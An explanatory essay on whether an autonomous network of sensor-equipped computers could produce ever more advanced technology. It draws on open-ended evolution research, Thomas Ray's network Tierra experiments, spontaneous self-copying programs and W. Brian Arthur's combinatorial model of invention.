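# Could a self-running network of computers with sensors develop ever more advanced technology?

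## What is being asked, and what would count as a yes?

A self-running network of computers with sensors is an imagined system of many connected machines that run continuously, take in readings from their surroundings, and have nobody telling them what to work on. The question is whether such a system could keep producing new and better technology. Technology here means any program, method or device that does something useful and that the system can keep, copy and build upon, such as a faster sorting routine or a recipe for an alloy. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to make lifelike processes happen in software, have long worked on a closely related question under the name "open-ended evolution". *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces that phrase back to at least 1991.

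The system uses ordinary parts. The computers have limited processor time and memory, so programs on the same machine can compete for them. The network carries programs and messages between machines. Sensors such as cameras, microphones and thermometers bring in numbers that no program in the system wrote. People can supply electricity and cooling and replace dead disks without invalidating the experiment, because this upkeep gives the programs no information about what to invent.

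Self-direction is harder to define. The network counts here as self-directed if people neither choose its tasks nor pick out its successes while it runs. People still have to build it and write its first programs, and those choices favour some outcomes over others from the start. A designer who writes a scoring rule on the first day has in effect set a permanent task, even without intervening again. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) distinguishes extrinsic adaptation, in which somebody states the goal in advance, from intrinsic adaptation, in which there is no stated goal and what benefits an organism changes with its surroundings and the other organisms. The full question concerns intrinsic adaptation, so evidence from systems with a human-written score is only partly relevant.

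### Three versions of the question

A great deal depends on what the network contains when someone switches it on.

In the blind start, the network holds only minimal programs that copy themselves, as in the 1990s experiment Tierra. Everything else has to arise from copying errors and competition. A yes here would be the most remarkable, because almost nothing in the result could come from human inventors except what the designers built into the machine's basic instructions.

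In the inherited start, the network begins with trained models and recorded human knowledge. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on enormous quantities of text until the program predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. A model tuned this way can also answer questions and write working computer code, but on its own it only turns one text into another. In a language-model agent, surrounding software runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results to it, stores notes in a memory, and repeats this for many steps. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in an evolving system, such models can both produce sensible variations on an existing program or text and judge which variations look worth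 pursuing. Both abilities come from human writing. The inherited start therefore skips an enormous amount of searching, but it makes the network's own inventions hard to tell from rearrangements of what people had already written.

With either start, the physical version also requires the network to make devices and test them in the world. Copying a program takes a moment and uses almost no resources, but making a device requires material and tools, and a failed test can wreck both.

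The answers could easily differ. A network might make no progress from a blind start but do well from an inherited one, or it might write better and better software for years without ever producing a working pump.

### Evolution, with twenty switches

Evolution, in the general sense, is change in a population through variation, inheritance and selection, whatever the copies are made of. Variation means that copies differ. Inheritance means that a copy resembles its original, including in the ways the original differed from others. Selection means that some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. All three are needed. Without variation, each generation repeats the last. Without inheritance, a chance improvement isn't passed on, and without selection, the population changes only by chance.

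An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that runs this process on purpose. A cycle might start with a hundred candidate solutions, which can be random at first. An evaluator, meaning whatever decides which variants stay, gives each one a score. The procedure deletes the worse-scoring half, then copies the remaining fifty, changing a small part of each copy at random and sometimes splicing two parents together. That brings the population back to a hundred, and the next cycle begins. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, objects that although such algorithms are effective on precise tasks, they often obscure a crucial part of natural evolution because they rely on an explicit scoring function and on building blocks that programmers fixed in advance.

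We can measure how many tries evolution saves by comparing it with plain guessing. A row of 20 on/off switches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings. If exactly one is right, someone who guesses whole settings at random should expect to need about a million tries.

Now add a dial that shows how many switches are right. Start from a random setting. In each round make a copy, flip each switch in the copy with a probability of 1 in 20, and keep the copy if the dial reads no lower than before. A random start has about ten switches wrong. When k switches are wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and leaves the other nineteen switches alone is k × 1/20 × (19/20)^19, or about k/53. So the average wait for the next improvement is at most about 53/k rounds. Adding up the waits from ten wrong switches down to one gives

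53 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 155 rounds.

Some copies happen to correct two switches at once, which lowers the figure slightly. If all twenty switches start out wrong, the figure rises to about 190.

The dial makes the search faster because it registers each correct switch, so the procedure can set the switches more or less one at a time instead of having to get all twenty right together. If the dial were replaced with a lamp that lights only when every switch is right, the search would wander and again need about a million tries. The difference grows with the number of switches. With 40, guessing takes about a trillion tries and the dial method fewer than 400.

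Real inventions rarely come with a measure that shows partial progress. A half-built radio, for example, receives nothing. Progress on hard problems depends heavily on stepping stones, which are intermediate results that are kept for other reasons and later make a harder result reachable.

The physical version needs separate treatment because its tests can take much longer. If each test takes a thousandth of a second, about a million blind guesses take roughly 17 minutes. If each test means building something and takes a day, the dial method takes about five months and blind guessing takes nearly 2,900 years.

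### Telling advance from mere change

Any network left running will change, whether or not its technology advances. Bedau and Packard give the example of a turbulent fluid, which keeps changing in complicated ways without evolving at all. To answer yes, we therefore need a way to distinguish advances from other changes, and the literature offers several.

Hughes and colleagues build theirs around an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be programs, designs or game strategies. The observer studies the first t of them, forms a statistical model, and uses it to predict a later one, artifact number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction, and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ with

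E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

However much the observer has already seen, in other words, something harder to predict is still to come. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that knowing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

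Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows only static. The observer soon learns the statistics of static, and after that no moment is more surprising than any other, so the output isn't novel. The second switches at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the output isn't learnable.

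Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them new and learn from them. An alien with vast aerospace knowledge would understand them perfectly and find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues also cite AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended. Nobody can watch a system forever, so an experiment can only give a yes for a finite period.

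Because this definition depends on an observer, the network would stop being open-ended for people if its inventions became too advanced for people to learn from, no matter how well the inventions worked. A system can also meet the definition without having found everything within its reach. Self-taught Go programs count as open-ended for human players, yet researchers have found strategies that beat such programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

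Under this definition, the inherited start may not be enough on its own. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for any observer who can model that collection, because it eventually stops surprising them. They allow that a model might recombine ideas without end if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. The network would need to include that checker as well as the model.

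The two inequalities don't measure usefulness. What counts as interesting depends only on which errors the observer chooses to measure, so a program that designed ever more elaborate wallpaper by learnable rules could satisfy both. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system set to explore all of mathematics, or all proteins, may produce little but obscure theorems and useless proteins.

### Counting what persists

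Bedau and Packard's older measure counts how often organisms use their genes and needs no predictions. In their test world, simulated bugs look for food on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each bug carries a table of 1,024 rules, one for every pattern of food it can sense nearby, and each rule specifies a move. Each rule is a gene with a counter that goes up by one whenever the bug acts on the rule. Offspring inherit the rule and its count, and a mutation resets the count to zero. Moving uses up food, so a rule whose count climbs over many generations must bring in at least as much food as it uses, or the bugs that carry it would have died out.

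Let P(t, u) be the fraction of all genes at time t that have a count of at least u. Useless genes mostly disappear early, so Bedau and Packard choose a threshold u₀ that few of them ever reach (75 in this world) and define evolutionary activity as

A(t) = −∂P(t, u)/∂u, evaluated at u = u₀.

This is, in effect, the share of genes whose counts are just passing the threshold at that moment. It stays at zero unless new genes are proving useful, so repeated rises above zero mean that useful new genes keep appearing.

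Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned the idea into a test for both simulations and fossils. They tracked how many kinds of thing exist at once (diversity), how long those kinds have lasted on average, and how fast new kinds prove able to last. Some things last by luck, so beside each simulation they ran a "neutral shadow", in which births, deaths and mutation rate match the original but chance alone determines which individuals reproduce and which die. They counted only persistence beyond the shadow's level as adaptation. The fossil record since the Cambrian, in two data sets of 7,111 and 3,358 families, showed new adaptations arriving and diversity growing with no visible limit. Echo, John Holland's simulated ecology in which agents fight, trade and mate, never showed that growth at any of the settings they tried. At best, it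 produced new adaptations while diversity stayed under a fixed limit. According to Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Tierra also fell short.

Channon later reported that his own artificial world, Geb, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. He took this as a reason to look for weaknesses in it.

The statistics have several weaknesses. A researcher must decide beforehand what to count, so they may not directly register the arrival of a wholly new kind of thing, as Bedau and colleagues concede. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) adds that they also miss changes in function, when a component takes on a new one or loses its old one. The word "unbounded" is also a problem, because the 1998 paper requires growth at least in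 proportion to time, for ever. A network with a fixed amount of memory can hold only so many different programs at once, so its diversity must eventually level off. In practice, an observer could see only that growth has not stopped yet.

A more important gap for this question is that the activity test does not separate novelties that build on earlier ones from novelties that do not. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes this gap, though it favours the test over its rivals. The gap matters because technology consists mainly of novelties that build on earlier ones. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, shows that a higher rate of novelty need not mean more building on earlier work. The agents live in a simulated world and leave written artifacts for one another. Two of the experimental conditions had higher rates of novelty than the standard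 one, but their artifacts were simpler, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, against 0.68 for the standard condition. Taking lineages into account as well, the paper attributes the extra novelty to noise. Its measures cover how intricate a text is and what it descends from, but not whether it is useful to anyone.

The activity measure at least reflects usefulness, but only usefulness to the carrier. A program that became steadily better at seizing memory from its neighbours would score very well.

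### A definition with reward in it, and no agreement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that novelty and learnability do not indicate whether an agent is getting better at anything. They study problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. They define the bit-equivalent of a given average reward as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the run so far, grows in proportion to time, so that the agent always needs new knowledge to keep improving.

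The twenty switches fail this test because twenty bits are enough to specify any setting, so no reward in that puzzle can require more than twenty bits of knowledge. An infinite number of options also fails if each is independent of the rest, because the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one, and useful knowledge accumulates far too slowly. Zhu and Van Roy's positive example resembles an endless row of switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The average amount is −1, and only about one switch in six helps. Turning on an unknown switch therefore lowers the reward on average, but the agent can always find more switches that help, and those it finds keep helping.

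This definition comes closer to technology than the others. It also assumes a reward, and a self-directed network has nobody to provide one.

No definition of open-ended evolution is generally accepted. López-Díaz and colleagues describe a field in which some researchers require only a continual supply of new things, while others also require complexity to grow without limit. Two papers from 2016 give formal definitions, neither of which requires anything the system produces to work. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* formalizes the second view by requiring that, for every moment, there is a later one at which the system is more complex by some chosen measure. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* instead compares a system with an isolated twin. The system must go on without repeating itself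 for longer than the twin could, and must follow paths that the twin never takes.

A test for ever more advanced technology can therefore borrow from these tests, but it needs one more requirement. New things should keep appearing over a stated period, with later ones descended from earlier ones. Some of them should also do a job better than their ancestors did, on a test that played no part in selecting them. A person can run that last test without compromising the network's self-direction, as long as the result is never fed back into the network.

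## What happened when self-copying programs evolved on a network with sensors?

A small version of the imagined network existed in the second half of the 1990s. In a project called network Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray and his colleagues at ATR, a research institute in Japan, released self-copying programs onto a network that at one point joined 156 computers. The programs could sense conditions on each machine and send their offspring to other machines, and nobody gave them a task. The project came close to a blind start, because the network at first held only copies of one hand-written program.

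### The original Tierra

Ray had built the original Tierra a few years earlier, as a simulated computer with its own small machine language. Its memory, usually about 60,000 bytes, held a few hundred digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time. Memory served as territory, and an organism had to claim a stretch of it before it could reproduce. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed organisms to make room. The organisms took turns executing instructions, so processor time served as their energy, and an organism that wasted its turns left few copies.

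Ray wrote the first organism by hand, in 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, claimed space for a daughter, copied itself into that space one instruction at a time, and set the daughter running as an independent organism. Tierra introduced errors by flipping random bits in memory, miscopying some instructions, and occasionally executing an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by shifting a number two places instead of one. It did not score the organisms, and a lineage lasted only as long as its members kept finding memory and processor time.

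Some organisms in this small world became parasites, which had no working copying routine of their own and executed a neighbour's instead. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, a 2025 paper on how self-copying relates to general-purpose computing, also mentions symbiosis among the results. Ray, in *Evolution of Complexity*, attributes much of the adaptation to coevolution, in which evolving organisms pose problems for one another or form one another's environment.

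According to Ray, Tierra always ends in permanent stasis, where the system keeps running but produces nothing new of note. Before that point, the community arguably became more complex, but individual organisms mostly did not. Tierra had variation, inheritance and selection throughout, so those three can't be enough to keep invention going.

### Giving the programs something to sense

Ray noticed that complexity on Earth had grown mostly in a few large steps, such as the origin of chromosomes and the origin of sex. The richest period followed the step from single-celled to many-celled life. Many-celled organisms are complex because their cells specialise, for example as nerve or liver cells. Ray treated threads, which let a program execute several parts of its code at the same time, as a digital counterpart to cells. He counted two threads as the same cell type if they executed the same set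 of instructions. His seed organism had two types, and he would call the experiment a success if evolution produced a third.

Ray expected a network to help for two reasons. It offered more room, whereas a single complex organism might have filled the original Tierra's memory by itself. It also offered variety, because processor time differed from machine to machine and from hour to hour. Network Tierra ran in the background on computers that people were using for other work, so it slowed down when those computers were busy. In later runs it also paused for twenty minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. Ray (1997) suggested in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* that natural selection might maintain or improve programs that foraged for processor time.

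The organisms sensed their surroundings only through a message called TPing. A machine that received one sent back a short record of its current state, including how many Tierra instructions it executed per second, how many organisms lived on it and how much memory it had. The time the exchange took measured the distance between the two machines. Each machine kept a list of the latest records from all the others, and the organisms could read entries from it. Their only sign of anything outside the network was a sudden drop in a machine's speed, which often meant that someone had started using it.

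The seed program of January 1997 had 320 bytes of code. It first found its first and last instructions to work out its length. Then it split into two threads, one for reproduction and one for sensing. The reproductive thread split again, and the two resulting threads each copied half of the code into the daughter's space. Meanwhile, the sensory thread split into eight, which fetched the records of different machines.

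The eight sensory threads then held a knockout tournament. They compared the machines in pairs by the ratio

speed ÷ number of organisms,

which is roughly the processor time that each inhabitant could expect. Four records survived the first round, two the second and one the third. The winner stayed in memory while seven new records came in to challenge it, and the tournament began again. When a daughter was ready, the reproductive thread looked up the current winner and sent the daughter there. The fastest machine didn't always win. One that executed 9,900 instructions a second for 237 organisms offered each of them about 42, while one half as fast with 89 organisms offered each about 55.

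### How the programs lost their senses

In the first tests, during 1996, the organisms gained nothing from sensing. Over 90% of migrating offspring disappeared, even on a local network, mainly because messages arrived faster than the receiving machines handled them. Organisms that sent their offspring away left almost no descendants, and the population soon evolved to reproduce on their own machines. By October, Joseph Hart, who worked on the communications software, had solved the transport problem. Ray had also added what he called an apocalypse, which periodically killed everything on one machine, so a lineage that never left its machine would eventually die out.

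In November the team ran the repaired system for about four days. Halfway through, a common type of organism no longer compared machines. It worked its way down the list, in effect sending its offspring to random places, and copied itself with eight threads instead of two. An organism collected at the end had lost its sensory thread and copied itself with sixteen threads.

Part of the reason was that Tierra gave every thread its own share of processor time, so extra copying threads made copying faster. This run allowed an organism at most sixteen threads, and copying threads normally came in powers of two because they multiplied by splitting. An organism that kept even one sensory thread could therefore have only eight for copying, but it could have sixteen if it gave up its senses.

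A larger test in December used about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe, and conditions seemed to favour sensing. Of some 500,000 readings of machine speed over two days, 37% were zero, which meant that the machine was asleep and any offspring sent there would die. Yet the sensory threads disappeared again, and the successful organisms picked destinations with a random-number generator. This could happen if organisms that chose at random copied themselves faster. By a rough calculation, an organism that lost 37% of its offspring to sleeping machines, but copied itself twice as fast as one with perfect senses that lost none, would still leave about 126 living offspring for every 100 left by the other.

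Ray suspected other handicaps. An organism lived only long enough to examine a few machines, and the speed of some machines may have changed too erratically for a reading to be very useful.

### A third type of cell

Software faults had also put the sensory threads at a disadvantage. In early November 1997, Hart and Ray's team corrected a bug that had made every organism read only about the first fifteen entries on the list, even when the network had 150 machines. Organisms that all choose among the same fifteen machines tend to crowd one another, while a rival that picks at random faces little competition on the rest of the network.

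After the repair, organisms on a network of sixty machines at ATR kept their senses through long periods of evolution for the first time. They also kept both groups of threads small, at 4 to 32 threads each, whereas organisms without senses had tended to add copying threads until they hit the limit, by then 256. In a second run, the team found organisms with two copies of a gene for thread development, one used by the reproductive threads and one by the sensory threads. Biologists regard gene duplication followed by divergence of the copies as a key feature of the evolution of complex organisms, but these two copies were still identical after a day of evolution.

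Ray's later analysis found that the sensory threads had split into two groups that executed different code and did different parts of the work, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray had hoped for this result, and it is the project's best evidence that organisms on a network can evolve a more complex organisation instead of only losing parts. But it was a single step, and it divided a job that Ray himself had written into the seed. If the organisms got better at anything, it was at finding processor time for themselves.

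People also did a lot of work between runs. The network directed itself during each run, but it never solved its problems with excess traffic, for instance. Mutant organisms came to request ever fresher readings, and TPing traffic grew by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Ray first made each request use ten times as much processor time. Later the team had the machines update their lists automatically, and eventually it removed the instruction for sending requests. On Valentine's Day 1997 somebody complained that Tierra was congesting the network, and the team went back to local tests. A full-scale test that August again produced too much traffic, as much as half of all traffic in and out of some sites.

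### Ray's verdict on scale and on the record

Ray did not believe that more computers would be enough, writing that merely enlarging the original Tierra "would certainly not cause an evolution of complexity or an escape from stasis". He put more hope in the variety of conditions that a network offers. He also described digital evolution as having "a very limited record of accomplishments", and pointed out that digital organisms had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text.

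Ray was unsure why digital evolution had produced so little. In the 1998 version of *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he thought that it had certainly not had enough time and space yet, but that computers might also be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry and never support anything as rich. He had no evidence for or against the second explanation. The first is consistent with his doubts about scaling up, since lack of space can be one obstacle without being the only one.

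The choice of machine language seemed to matter a lot. In earlier work, Ray had compared four languages and found plenty of evolution in two of them and little in the other two. On the network, even the copying instruction made a difference. While it moved four bytes at a time, the size of the dominant organisms jumped from 640 bytes to 512 and then to 256. When Ray changed it to move one byte at a time, organisms of many sizes appeared. He had no theory to predict which changes would help, and said he was going by intuition.

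### Self-copiers that nobody wrote

Both versions of Tierra needed a hand-written ancestor. However, when a software fault cut a machine off from incoming messages, the next apocalypse left it executing random code. Occasionally this code claimed some memory, wrote something into it and divided, which increased the number of organisms. Ray called this pseudo-replication, because the offspring almost certainly didn't carry their parents' code. If they had, their numbers would have grown exponentially until they filled the memory.

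Other researchers did get true self-copiers to arise without an ancestor. John Koza found some by randomly searching programs written in Lisp, and Andrew Pargellis observed them in a Tierra-like system called Amoeba in the 1990s. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea further back, to Nils Barricelli's early experiments, in which self-copying structures formed among simple interacting elements.

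In *Computational Life* (2024), the most thorough recent study, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 (2^17) programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language had ten instructions, which moved a reading or writing position, changed a byte by one, copied a byte from one position to the other, or made a loop. All other byte values did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the 128 bytes as a single program, and cut it in half again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other because they read and wrote in the same memory that held their code, but nothing in the system rewarded copying.

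To detect a takeover without reading every program, the team measured

H − K/n,

where H is the average information per byte when each byte is taken by itself, K is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes. K is impossible to compute exactly, so they used the size of a compressed file instead. Random bytes don't compress, so the two terms cancel and the result is near zero. A soup full of copies of one program still contains a mixture of bytes but compresses to almost nothing, so the result jumps.

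It jumped in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Only 3 runs in 1,000 jumped within the first 128 epochs, so self-copiers were rarely present at the start. The proportion of runs that jumped stayed about the same when the team switched off random mutation. The team concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

Two years later, members of the same team revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a self-copier directly by running a candidate for five generations beside random bytes and checking how much of it survives. This let them distinguish the first appearance of a self-copier from its spread. The interacting soup needed about 5 million program tests on average to produce its first self-copier, while drawing 64 new random bytes for each test took 29 million. But a random program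 in this language contains only two or three instructions. When the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 tests. Making it easier to line up the reading and writing positions as well reduced that to 94,000.

The result means that interaction between programs has no special role in producing self-copiers in this system. It doesn't mean that any random process would produce them, because people who knew the language chose those mixtures. Knierim and colleagues found that interaction matters at the next stage, because a self-copier can't take over the soup without it. They also found that when they stopped programs from building up long sequences out of previously copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

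Self-copying programs did not arise in some languages. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none after billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although a hand-written one spread quickly when they added it. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a modified version of the language. They suspect that length is a large part of the explanation, but like Ray, they have no general theory of which languages will produce self-copiers.

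For the blind start, at least in a suitable language, producing the first self-copier is easier than what comes afterwards. The most suggestive case is a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, running 16-byte programs on a grid. The first self-copiers to spread there used the chip's stack, a storage area that programs fill one item at a time. Several variants often lived side by side until self-copiers that used the chip's block-copy instructions replaced them. Nobody selected for this improvement, but it was only an improvement in copying, and human engineers had already built the better method into the chip.

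### Larger and faster machines

Ray thought that digital evolution had not yet had enough time and space, and hardware has since become far more powerful. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the older limits by comparing Avida, a system similar to Tierra, with a flask of *E. coli* in a well-known long-term experiment. Avida running on one processor and the flask each produce about 200 million offspring a day. The bacteria divide only about six times a day in an effective population of 30 million, while Avida goes through 20,000 generations a day with a population of 10,000. Small populations may miss rare innovations and have little room for many species to interact.

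The researchers used the Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip the size of a dinner plate that Cerebras makes for training AI models. It has hundreds of thousands of small processors, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and links to its neighbours, so it resembles a very dense network of computers. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) report runs on it with 226.1 million individuals over 5 million generations, or more than a quadrillion births, which took about ten minutes. Avida on a single processor would need about 15,000 years to match that.

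However, the individuals in those runs were placeholders that the researchers used to test methods for tracing ancestry. In the 2024 version, each individual was little more than a fitness number, which mutation raised or lowered, and a tag that recorded its descent. Such a population can evolve higher numbers but can't invent anything. The runs show that the hardware can support evolution on this scale, but they didn't test whether real self-copying programs would stagnate.

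DISHTINY, a system that Moreno developed with Charles Ofria, simulates more complex organisms. Its virtual cells run evolving programs and can form cooperative groups with their neighbours, so it can be used to study the step towards many-celled life that interested Ray. Moreno and colleagues ran it on 64 processors of a computer cluster without making them wait for one another. Each processor ran at 92% of the speed it would have had alone, compared with 47% when they all had to synchronise. With 3,600 cells on each processor, the test had about 230,000 cells, roughly a thousandth of the population on the wafer.

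Distributed hardware can still influence evolution in ways that nobody intended, as lost messages did in network Tierra. On the wafer, many lineages drifted from the bottom of the chip to the top. This happened because migration between processors was slightly easier in that direction, not because of any trait of the individuals, and the small bias added up over many generations.

Enlarging the world may also add little complexity. Channon found that in Geb, the artificial world that passed the activity test, the complexity of the most complex individual grows only with the logarithm of the world's size and of the limit on each individual's brain. Each tenfold increase in both therefore adds the same fixed amount of complexity. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) discuss this finding in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*. They concluded that the artificial-life models of the day couldn't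 reach the degree of open-endedness seen in biology, and that researchers didn't understand its mechanisms well enough to build a system that had it.

The newer work on self-copying programs gives no reason to change that judgement. Knierim and colleagues made the emergence of self-copiers look less remarkable than it had in 2024, but they did not find a way past stasis. Moreno and colleagues still say that many biological processes cannot be simulated satisfactorily, and that small populations make it hard to study how multicellular life arises. Their chip now allows the large populations that such experiments have lacked, but the 2024 study left more demanding models, in which individuals interact intensively, to future work.

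## How can simple parts be built up into complex technology?

In Tierra, new programs arose from old ones mainly through copying errors, and individual programs rarely became more complex. Human technology, by contrast, has grown largely through inventors combining existing devices into new ones, which later serve as parts in other devices.

In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book, the economist W. Brian Arthur traces one such chain. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube, hoping to amplify faint radio signals. The new tube, the triode, didn't do this by itself, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with ordinary circuit components to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement of coils, capacitors and resistors gave an oscillator, which produced radio waves of a single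 pure frequency. With further components, the oscillator led to modern transmitters and receivers, and then to broadcasting. The triode could also act as a switch. Engineers wired such switches into logic circuits, and logic circuits into early computers. All this took about four decades.

Arthur claims that every technology comes about this way. The jet engine needed compressors, gas turbines and machine tools precise enough to make them. The polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA in the laboratory, combined existing ways of isolating DNA, separating its strands and rebuilding them. Arthur includes even penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found in a mould, because it became a treatment only through existing methods of isolating, purifying and delivering the active substance. He admits that deciding which of these count as its parent technologies is partly a matter of taste.

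Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), contrasts combining parts with accumulating small changes. He argues that small changes improve a helicopter or a mobile phone once it exists, but no series of small changes to a piston engine produces a jet engine. He thinks biology relies mainly on small changes and that combination occurs but is rare. The contrast is less sharp if evolution means variation, inheritance and selection. Combining parts is one way to produce variants, the new device inherits its parts from older ones, and there must still be some way of selecting which devices to keep.

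*An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and what the theory allows us to predict. Another weakness is that Arthur picked his historical cases with hindsight, and that in all of them people chose the parts for a purpose. He says himself that technology builds itself only through human agency, as a coral reef does through the activity of small organisms. The cases show that inventions build on earlier ones, but they don't show how far combining parts would get without human inventors.

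### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the term "adjacent possible" for what a system can reach next. *Kauffman's Law* (Kauffman, 2004) defines the adjacent possible of a set of chemicals as the new molecules that can form from the existing ones. An essay on the website of the radio station WEKU (2011) gives his example of a flask with 1,000 kinds of organic molecules, whose adjacent possible is everything new that could form in a single reaction step. Kauffman also applies the idea to technology. Engineers could build radio transmitters once they had the oscillator, but computers still required several more inventions.

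Each new part enlarges the adjacent possible. The flask's 1,000 kinds of molecule can form 500,500 pairs, counting each kind with itself, and one new kind adds 1,001 more. This growth also makes blind search harder, because there are more combinations to try and most are useless. Kauffman proposed as a law that life moves into the adjacent possible, on average, as fast as it can sustain, though he said he was very unsure of it.

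### Random wiring and a list of needs

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in *Complexity* in 2006), Arthur and Polak had a computer combine parts at random, with no engineer involved. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn a pattern of 0s and 1s on their input pins into another pattern on their output pins. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that it would be hard for a computer to determine whether some combination of papermaking and the Haber process (a way of making ammonia) did anything useful. A computer can, however, calculate exactly what any combination of circuits does. A truth table, which lists the outputs for every possible input, completely describes a circuit's behaviour.

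Most of the experiments started with one kind of part, the NAND gate. It has two inputs and one output, which is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can make up any logic circuit, so they were enough in principle.

Arthur and Polak also wrote a list of needs, each a truth table for a useful function. The simplest was NOT, which swaps 1 and 0. Others included adding two numbers, comparing two numbers, and checking whether every input was 1, for up to fifteen inputs. The list had 87 needs, counting each size of a function separately, and it never changed in the basic design.

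At each step the program picked between 2 and 12 parts at random and wired them together at random, without loops. It kept trying combinations until it found a useful circuit or reached a set limit. A circuit was useful if it came closer to meeting one of the needs than any existing circuit did, or if it did the same job as an existing one with fewer parts. The program then sealed the useful circuit into a single unit, like a chip, and added it to the stock of parts. If the new circuit improved on an old one, it also replaced the old one inside every larger circuit.

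The list worked like the dial in the puzzle of the twenty switches, because the program kept circuits that were only partly right. One circuit, TECH-712, got the two higher digits of a 2-bit sum right and the lowest digit wrong. The program later made a working 2-bit adder by adding parts that corrected the lowest digit.

Arthur and Polak usually stopped a run after 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing. By then the most complex circuits included an AND with eight inputs, a test of whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and an adder for 4-bit numbers, though a single run didn't necessarily produce them all. Progress came in bursts. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, might appear after about 32,000 steps, and adders for 2-, 3- and 4-bit numbers would follow soon after. The order of discovery affected what came later. In one run the program found implication before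 the more basic NOT, and used implication heavily as a part until simpler parts replaced it. Some of the harder needs went unmet, and which ones varied from run to run.

The simulation built up a toolbox for many problems at once, whereas a genetic algorithm usually breeds many attempts at one problem. The review of Arthur's book leaves out this important difference when it describes the simulation as a standard kind of genetic algorithm.

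A longer list of needs produced a more varied stock of parts but slowed progress towards any particular complex circuit. When Arthur and Polak tried a list of 13 needs that they considered useful for building adders, an 8-bit adder, which adds numbers up to 255, appeared within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. (Arthur's 2009 essay includes the 8-bit adder among the results of the general run, but the original paper attributes it to a more streamlined design.)

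### Why blind search could not have found the adder

An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, eight for each number, and these can take 2^16 = 65,536 different patterns. For each pattern it must give nine output digits, eight for the sum and one for the final carry. Its truth table therefore has 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 entries, each of them 0 or 1, and the number of possible tables of that size is

2^(9 × 65,536) ≈ 10^177,554.

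Only one of the possible tables adds correctly. A computer that had tested a trillion tables a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30, too few to make any real difference to the odds of finding the correct one.

Wiring gates at random is more likely to produce an adder than picking truth tables at random, because small random circuits tend to compute simple functions and addition is very regular. The chance is still negligible, since the usual adder design takes about 70 NAND gates and there are more than 10^200 ways to wire that many gates to 16 inputs.

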